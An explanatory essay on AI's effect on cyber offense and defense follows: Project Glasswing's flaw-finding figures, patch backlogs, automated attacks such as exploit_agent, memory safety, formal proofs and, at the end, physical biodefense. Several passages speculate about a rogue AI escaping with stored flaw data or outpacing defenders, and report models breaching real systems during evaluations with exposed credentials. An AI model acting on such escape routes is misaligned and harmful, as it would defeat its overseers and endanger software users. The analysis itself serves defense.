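Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device maker Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and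 gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were old, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Maintainers have patched all of these.

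In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

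By October the total was far larger. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its scans of open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic surveyed only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because companies often repair their own products quietly. The figures also include all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

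### Access for vetted defenders

Security teams sometimes have to attack their own systems to test them, but a model with strict safeguards will refuse to help. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards for people it has vetted. The program's Defense Access covers work such as analyzing flaws and taking apart malicious programs. Red Team Access adds authorized break-in tests. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing's members move into it. Individuals such as open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, so defenders no longer have to work for a large company to qualify.

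The safeguards differ greatly between access tiers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Above the lowest tier, protection against misuse therefore depends mostly on how well Anthropic vets applicants and monitors what they do.

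### The backlog in open-source software

Anyone may use and change open-source software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Because the work happens in public, outsiders can follow what happens after someone reports a flaw.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real. They agreed that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

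Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so its count was probably too low. It also conceded that its reports were adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The May counts of reports and patches, which cover flaws of every severity, come from a message that Openwall (2026), a security project, posted at the time. Anthropic (2026) keeps the current counts on a public dashboard.

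| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws that were patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week and counted about 23 patches a week. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if the reports stopped. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some of those will be wrong.

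There is also a backlog of flaws that have not yet been reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would choose not to fix. Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

### What the critics counted

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy," and that Anthropic would not release details. The company has since revealed more flaws in a public ledger. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, the ledger holds a *hash*, a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that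 it matches the one in the ledger.

Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mosk cites tests in which Mythos clearly leads at a related skill, building exploits. On the ExploitBench benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Mozilla's tenfold jump is good evidence that Mythos is also better at finding flaws, but it was not a controlled test, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

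The harshest assessment came from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted a figure of 421 on the dashboard in September, so by that measure maintainers released about 200 fixes in two months, not 15.

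Other parts of the criticism hold up better. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Eighteen of the published flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, judged six to be real but minor, and had yet to assess nine. Curl now receives so many reports, from all sources, that since October its maintainers have accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, so those flaws no longer get a secrecy period.

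The 94.2 percent rate of real findings covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms have checked, about a sixth of the total, so more than half of curl's reports can still be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers will not fix. By contrast, the scanning service sends many reports unchecked, at the projects' request, leaving the maintainers to check them.

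VulnCheck also examined whether attackers use the flaws Anthropic finds. By November 9 it had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto, a file server. The rate may be low because Anthropic found these flaws before attackers did, or because attackers never wanted them.

### Mosk's comparison

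Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure Glasswing's effect on the whole contest between defenders and attackers. He compared the change at companies that got the model with the change at companies that did not, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new kind of attack.

The companies with access are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei and Lenovo, which make similar products and could never get the model, though they had Chinese models. Mosk followed both groups from October 2025 to September 2026, covering six months before the launch and six months after. As a check, he also used 26 large companies from outside China, but only until May, because some may have joined Glasswing in June.

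Before the launch, a Glasswing company disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Access raised disclosures by about 120 percent, or 36 a month, compared with the Chinese firms. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times. The rise was not limited to the memory-safety flaws that AI finds most easily, and the number of flaws credited to each company's own team rose from about 4 a month to 32. Epoch AI counted a similar spike at 21 large software organizations. The increase was only about 40 percent, and less certain, compared with the non-Chinese companies, partly because that comparison ends after two months and the biggest rise came later.

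Mosk used public catalogs of exploited flaws to see how often attackers used each one, which is the more important question. He calls a flaw a zero-day only if attackers were already using it when it became public, so the term leaves out some flaws that the software's maker hasn't found.

| Share of disclosed flaws that attackers used | Change against Chinese firms | Change against large non-Chinese firms |
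|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | −65% | −37% (could be chance) |
| Within three months of disclosure | −45% (could be chance) | −66% |
| Already at disclosure (zero-days) | −71% | −61% |

These shares fell because the companies disclosed more flaws, while the number that attackers exploited did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If the companies went from disclosing 380 flaws a month to disclosing 760, those 6.5 flaws would fall from 1.7 percent of the total to 0.9 percent.

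Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning code would lower the share of zero-days almost automatically, because people often discover a zero-day by catching someone using it, while a flaw found in a scan isn't linked to an attack. With only thirteen companies in the treated group, Mosk regards the fall as "suggestive rather than established."

The study is evidence against the serious fear that publishing so many flaws would set off a wave of attacks. Public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Yet attackers did not visibly exploit more flaws, perhaps because they have limited time and pick only the most profitable ones. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate. They rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies but not a moderate rise or fall.

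Independent researchers also helped by shifting to other companies' products, since the large companies were now searching their own code. Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing companies' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products.

Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may tell foreign organizations. If China had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products late, a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with zero days for Glasswing companies' products. Only eight Chinese flaws in the main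 window had known attacks within three months, too few for a reliable comparison. Mosk also cannot see whether users installed the fixes, so he measures how fast companies repair their products, not how safe their customers are.

### Why company repairs kept pace

Open-source maintainers fell behind, but Mosk found that companies with the model repaired flaws as quickly as before. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries on to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Groups that package Linux for users also kept up, fixing flaws a median of one day after publication.

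The difference is partly due to who does the repairs. A company pays people to fix its own product, and they need nobody else's agreement, while an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who receives a stranger's report after work. Businesses that bought a scanning tool from Anthropic used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source projects had patched in months. Anthropic credits this largely to the businesses fixing their own code.

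The two measurements also count different things. Mosk times only the repairs that companies have finished and published, while Anthropic counts every report, including those nobody has acted on. For example, a company might once have received 20 reports a month and fixed them all within 30 days. If it now receives 100, fixes 20 within 30 days and leaves 80 waiting, its average repair time stays the same, because the average excludes the 80 unfixed flaws, which outsiders cannot see.

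Companies may well have a backlog of unrepaired flaws. The first 10,000 serious flaws took about a month to find, but Mosk estimates that the thirteen companies' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. Not all of the unpublished flaws are waiting for a repair, because a company can fix a flaw in its own cloud service without telling anyone. Still, the claim that vendor fixes did not slow is safe only for flaws that became public.

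### Human attackers so far

Data covering all software are also mixed. VulnCheck (2026) identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers were using 23 percent of them by the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. But they exploited the others sooner, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 to 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Exploitation was already increasing before Glasswing. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported that the number of serious new flaws exploited doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

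Garrity, though critical of Anthropic, thinks that so far AI is more likely to help defenders than attackers. The evidence leans that way for large software companies whose attackers have weaker models than they do. Those companies found and fixed many flaws that nobody seems to have been using, and the fixes did not cause more attacks. But the companies have not yet shown that they can remove the flaws attackers rely on, because the number of zero-days has not fallen. It could plausibly fall later, since most of the zero-days that attackers used in mid-2026 were probably developed before the launch.

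The position is worse for open-source software. Each flaw reported to an overworked maintainer is known to one more group but still unfixed. If attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview before the maintainers catch up, the attackers can find many of the same flaws themselves. Anthropic has put more money into the problem. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

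### A rogue AI with a better model

Mosk's data doesn't cover attackers whose models are stronger than the defenders'. He notes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on both sides' abilities. If a company's newest system went rogue, it would start out ahead of the defenders.

Mozilla searched Firefox with one of the best public models of early 2026 and found fewer than 30 flaws. The next model found 271. So code that a good model has searched can still hold many flaws that a better one would find, and a rogue AI one generation ahead of the defenders might find a similar number. It couldn't use flaws the defenders had already patched, but any they missed could be enough for an attack.

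Anthropic holds details of thousands of software flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed. A model that escaped from the company with those files might not have to search for flaws at all, because it would already have ways into software that people use all over the world. So would a spy who stole the files. The list becomes more useful to an attacker as the backlog of unfixed flaws grows.

### What would settle it

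For human attackers, the best test is whether the number of zero-days in Glasswing companies' products falls. These products have about four a month, or 24 in six months, and chance alone would often move that total by five in either direction. A 20 percent fall over six months would also be about five, too few to distinguish from chance. Over two years, the expected total is 96 and chance would move it by about ten, while a 20 percent fall would remove 19. Useful evidence should therefore arrive by 2028, unless attackers' models improve enough by then to hide the effect.

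Anthropic's ledger could be used to answer this question sooner. When investigators catch attackers using a flaw, Anthropic could say whether it had already found that flaw and, if so, prove it with a hash it had already published. Dozens of such cases would show what share of attackers' flaws defenders already knew about, which is the figure needed for the flaw-finding model. They would also show how often defenders knew about a flaw but failed to fix it in time.

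To test whether patching can protect software from a stronger AI, developers could have each new model search programs that the previous model had searched and maintainers had then fully patched. If a new model finds 270 serious flaws in such a program, the next one 60 and the one after that 10, then even a rogue AI a generation ahead would have little left to find. If every generation finds hundreds more, searching and patching will never make that program safe against a smarter attacker, and defenders will need software whose security they can prove.

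## Whether hardened software can reach everyone

Software that has been proved secure, like an ordinary patch, protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. The patch gap therefore includes both the time the software's maker takes to write and release a fix and the time everyone who uses the software takes to install it. So far AI has mostly helped with the maker's part. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a water pump controller may run the same software for fifteen years.

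In 2017 hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit reporting agency Equifax, using a flaw that already had a patch. Apache, the group that maintains the affected web software, had announced the flaw in early March, and Equifax's staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and make a full inventory of its systems.

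### Organizations that patch late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use Equifax as an example of a "trailing-edge organization," one that depends on old software, has too few security staff and is slow to install patches. They think most companies are more like Equifax than Google. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that whether AI favors attack or defense matters little to such organizations, because the question rests on the assumption that defenders will spend more as the danger grows.

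Neglecting security has often made financial sense, because skilled attackers are scarce and can't attack everyone. Suppose breaking into a small dental practice takes $20,000 worth of a hacker's time and brings in $5,000. A criminal looking for profit won't attack it, however bad its security is. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the practice becomes a worthwhile target even though its security is no worse than before.

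AI also helps attackers build exploits sooner after a patch comes out. The patch shows which lines of code were wrong, and a model can work backward from them to an exploit. One of the paper's writers built exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using only the published descriptions, the projects' public code history and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

Cheaper attacks and faster attacks hurt different organizations. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch is released to build a working exploit. A company that installs patches within 14 days is never exposed to it, and one that takes 150 days is exposed for 120. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the first company is exposed for 13 days and the second for 149. Faster attacks therefore do the most damage to organizations that patch reasonably quickly. Cheaper attacks hurt the slow ones, which were already exposed but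 had been protected by being too unimportant to attack.

AI also gives some help to organizations that patch late. A model that reads network traffic can list every machine a company owns, and might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But someone has to fit the tool to each company's network, and many of these organizations cannot fill the security jobs they already have. Murphy and Stone expect companies to rush to hire specialists after a wave of attacks, when there would not be enough of them. They want governments to pay for security audits at small firms and to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, since much of the damage from a break-in falls on customers and the public. Organizations can also move to cloud services, where the provider can install the patches for them.

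### Autumn 2026

These were forecasts in 2025, and for a while the evidence was mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. This fits Mosk's finding that attackers had not visibly exploited more flaws in the products of companies with access to Mythos Preview.

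In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post describing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported break-ins by *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Many of these programs were built for companies to test their own defenses. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

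The flaws were old. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a passage from the post that attributes the change to the speed, persistence and low cost of attacks that combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it has seen. This suggests that defense is possible but may not reach everyone, because the advice had been available for years to organizations that did not follow it.

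Google's evidence is more directly relevant to the patch gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system run by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appears, the system infers the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it, all without human involvement. Stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

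Attackers can study a patch to learn how to break into systems that haven't installed it. A vendor that repairs a hundred extra flaws protects customers who update promptly, but it also shows attackers a hundred more ways into the machines of those who don't. Vendors should still repair flaws, since attackers can also find them on their own. But by increasing the number of patches, AI can widen the difference in safety between a large technology company and a school that is slower to update.

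Attackers' AI is still unreliable. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October 21 patches for two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, but most did not work. The AI frameworks that attackers use are also noisy, so an organization that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them. However, many organizations that patch late do not monitor their networks, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

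Prompt patching would not have been enough in every case, because attackers exploit some flaws, called zero-days, before a patch exists. Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, though a single month could be an outlier.

### Devices nobody can patch

Some machines will never get another update. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The fix was simple, and web companies installed it quickly. But the same library was inside industrial controllers and network equipment, whose owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Murphy and Stone note that this took weeks, or never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

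Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes the agency's advice to replace out-of-support technology or bring it back into support. For a hospital, this can mean buying a new scanner when the old one still takes good pictures. AI makes it easier to find flaws in the old scanner, but the hospital still has to pay for the new one.

### Rewriting code in safer languages

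Because patching one flaw at a time leaves so many organizations behind, some engineers want to remove whole classes of flaws before the software ships. One way is to write it in a *memory-safe* language such as Rust. In C, an older language, an overlong label like the one in the smart-card example can spill into neighboring memory unless the programmer remembers to check its length. Safe Rust checks the length automatically and stops the program before it writes past the end. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, also rejects code that could use memory after releasing it.

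The best evidence that this works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Google got most of this improvement by writing new code in safe languages. It left most of the old code alone, on the theory that old code has fewer flaws left. That theory looks weaker now that Mythos Preview has found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, because the earlier data could only count flaws that somebody had found.

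AI could translate the old code too. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed this for important open-source software in *The Great Refactor* (2025). Murphy and Stone objected at the time that AI was much worse at restructuring old programs than at writing new ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so persuading maintainers to replace working code may now be harder than rewriting it. Rewriting a library also doesn't fix the copies already inside old devices.

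Memory safety would have prevented Heartbleed, but not the theft from Equifax, because the software exploited at Equifax was written in Java, which is already memory-safe. Its flaw let attackers run commands by putting them in a web request.

### Proving that code is correct

A mathematical proof can rule out many more kinds of flaw. Programmers write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Then they prove that the code meets it for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. Tests can only try some inputs, which is how a flaw in one line of FFmpeg went undetected through five million tests.

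The classic example of software proved correct is seL4, a *kernel* (the core of an operating system, which controls programs' access to memory and devices). Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and roughly 20 person-years of work. At that rate, proving the 40 million lines of Linux correct would take about 90,000 person-years.

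A small proved core can still protect a large unproved system. In a later test, DARPA gave hackers control of a part of an unmanned helicopter's computer that ran ordinary Linux on top of seL4, and they could not break out into the rest. When engineers use such proofs today, they mostly divide the system into compartments and prove that the walls between them hold.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but only 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Models have since become far better at Lean. About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with proof code a computer can check, according to the Xena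 Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Mathematics is an easier case than software, though, because the theorem is usually short and people agree on what it means. Nobody has a full specification of what a hospital's records system should do. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work will be writing specifications. A mistake in a specification is dangerous because the program can still be proved to meet it. For example, a program might provably release a patient's records only to someone with a valid password, but a thief with a stolen password would still get them.

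Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything around the code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that had been proved correct and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about things like the operating system, from faulty specifications and from the proof tools. None was in the part of the protocol the proofs covered. Assumptions about hardware can also be wrong. In 2018 researchers described Spectre, an attack that exploits the shortcuts many processors take to run faster and can steal secrets even from programs without a software bug.

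### Blocking an exploit before the patch

Proofs and rewrites take time, and so does testing a patch on a system that cannot go down. Shirudo, which OpenAI and Cisco released in November 2026, is meant to protect Linux machines in the meantime. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An AI agent finds a flaw or reads a new disclosure, then reproduces the attack.
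2. It writes a *shield*, a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel and blocks the specific behavior the attack needs.
3. The agent checks that the shield stops the attack and that the service still runs. The operator can first let the shield observe without blocking anything.
4. Once the operator approves, each machine verifies the shield's digital signature and loads it without restarting.
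5. The shield is retired when the real patch arrives.

An agent here does much the same work as exploit_agent, but uses the result to close the security hole. Once the shield is running, it is a fixed rule, so it is close to a passive defense.

The public evidence for Shirudo is one controlled test, in which a shield blocked an attack on a running search service. LeMagIT's *Shirudo* (2026) calls the approach a stopgap that has yet to be tested in the real world. It helps most where there is already a capable team, because someone has to install it beforehand and judge whether a shield might block legitimate requests. It does nothing for an old scanner running Windows. Fully automatic shields would avoid the staffing problem, but Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon does not think autonomous defenses are mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders than for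 attackers, who lose little if their AI crashes a hospital server by accident, whereas a defender's AI that does so may stop an operation.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

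This group has long used sham interviews. According to the FBI, in 2024 one of its members posed as a recruiter and sent an employee of a Japanese cryptocurrency software company a coding test that contained malicious code. The group got in by deceiving the employee, which no vendor's patch could have prevented, and stole about $308 million from DMM Bitcoin, an exchange that used the company's software.

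In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the Binance theft should not count as an AI attack, because the only new element was a hijacked AI tool that belonged to Binance, and the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence of how much AI strengthens attackers, and better evidence that a company can create a new way in by giving an AI tool access to its systems. Whoever controls such a tool can do whatever the company allows it to do, even if every program involved works as specified.

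### If all software were sound

Attackers would then have to rely on people, permissions and hardware. They could still trick an accountant into making a payment, bribe an administrator, use a password that someone left in a public file, or hide instructions where an AI agent will read them. They could also earn the trust of the people who maintain a piece of software. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent about two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, in order to plant a back door in it. Flooding a website with traffic would also still work.

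A rogue AI could use most of these methods. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better code would not have stopped those break-ins. Still, sound software would prevent the attacks that scale best. In 2017, one Windows flaw let the WannaCry worm spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft released the patch. A con artist, even an automated one, has to deceive each organization separately.

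### Counting the last machines

The number of flaws that vendors fix is a poor measure of whether the fixes reach late patchers. Average installation times are not much better, since Equifax would have had an excellent average despite leaving a critical flaw unpatched. Murphy and Stone recommend that each organization set a target for installing critical patches on 100 percent of the affected machines and measure how close it comes.

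The same measure would work for a whole country. For each serious patch, researchers could scan the internet and publish the share of exposed machines still vulnerable after 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, separately for hospitals, utilities, schools and small firms. They would compare these figures with the date of the first working exploit. If the share of hospitals' machines still vulnerable when an exploit appears falls from 40 percent to 5 percent over two years, hardened software is reaching them. If it stays at 40 percent while vendors fix ten times as many flaws, the gains are going to organizations that were already fairly safe.

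Scans miss machines behind a firewall, including many medical devices and factory controllers, so regulators or insurers would have to inspect a sample of them on site. They should count a device that can no longer receive updates as unpatched until someone replaces it or disconnects it from the network.

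## Stopping an unknown pathogen with masks, clean air and early detection

Attackers seem to have a larger advantage in biology than in software. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND identify five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, which Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes. Four of them favor attackers:

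1. Speed: a pathogen spreads by itself once someone releases it, while companies need months or years to develop, test and produce a vaccine.
2. Cost: making something dangerous is far cheaper than protecting a population against it.
3. Choice: scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens. An attacker needs only one and picks the time and place, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
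4. Failure: attackers can fail many times and try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

The fifth favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI supplies expertise.

Defending against a virus can cost far more than making one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government spent over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for the whole country, whereas a researcher made a related animal virus for about $100,000. The offense-defense balance, attack cost divided by defense cost, is then about 0.0001. If a real attack cost ten times as much, it would still be only about 0.001.

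### A barrier works against any pathogen

A defense can cost much more than the attack and still be affordable. Snyder-Beattie compares two thought experiments. In the first, an attacker and a defender each release a substance into a box with one person inside, and the attacker probably wins. In the second, ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first person. The defender may lose that person but can wall off the other nine. Real populations resemble the second case, because people are spread out and no virus or bacterium can get through a wall.

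Barriers take away the advantage an attacker gets from choosing the pathogen. They also reduce the attacker's advantage in speed if people already have the equipment when an outbreak starts. They don't close the cost gap between attack and defense, but one stockpile covers every pathogen that people inhale, so defenders don't have to pay again for each new threat.

Snyder-Beattie's four-pillars plan therefore starts with respirators, clean buildings and early detection. These would keep people alive and power stations running until vaccines and drugs, the fourth pillar, were ready. He thought the first three might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

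*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much protection such a plan would need. It assumes a near-worst-case pathogen and a near-best-case public response, in which everyone follows the rules, and concludes that physical defenses are plausible. The study, also from RAND, was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, so it is not a fully independent check on Snyder-Beattie's ideas.

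### Respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Its *protection factor* is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means 1 percent of the particles get in. Based on his estimates, Snyder-Beattie prefers elastomeric respirators to the alternatives.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
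|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |

Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered. Valveless models filter the air in both directions. If an infected person and a coworker both wear a valveless model with a protection factor of 100, 1 percent of the particles get out of the first mask and 1 percent of those get into the second, a 10,000-fold reduction. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles.

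It works only while people wear the masks. Suppose each patient would infect 15 others if nobody took precautions, which is about as contagious as measles in a population without immunity. If a tenth of that transmission happens while people are unmasked, for example at family meals, and masks cut the rest 10,000-fold, each patient still infects

15 × (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 1.5

others, and the outbreak grows. Nearly all the remaining infections happen without masks, so better filters would hardly help. To stop the outbreak with masks alone, people would have to reduce the unmasked share to below one fifteenth, or about 7 percent.

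A poor fit also weakens protection. Patel and colleagues use a protection factor of 200, the geometric mean from a US government laboratory's tests of some elastomeric models. American workplace regulators assign half-mask respirators a factor of only 10, because they plan for the wearers with the worst fit. The geometric mean can be high even when some wearers get little protection. If half of workers get a factor of 2,000 and half get 20, the geometric mean is 200, but workers on average inhale 2.5 percent of the particles, as if everyone had a factor of 40. A beard can break the seal, and some health workers dislike these masks because it is hard to talk through them.

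The masks are cheap for the protection they offer. Patel and colleagues estimate that the United States needs about 16 million workers to keep food, water, power and other vital services going. At $25 each, respirators for all of them would cost $400 million. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he was fairly confident of getting the price down to $10 and that a mask would last 20 years in storage, which would work out to 50 cents per person a year. Manufacturers typically allow only five to ten years for the facepiece and two to five for the filters, so the stockpile would cost more to maintain than he suggests.

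### Cleaning indoor air

Clean air protects people who have taken off their masks. The simplest method is a fan that pushes air through a filter. One homemade unit that Patel and colleagues cite cost about $70 and delivered 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour. In an office of 300 cubic meters, that is four *air changes* an hour. Each air change removes about 63 percent of the particles if nobody adds more.

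Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light, usually 222 nanometers. It damages microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps cut the concentration of live bacteria by 98 percent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour.

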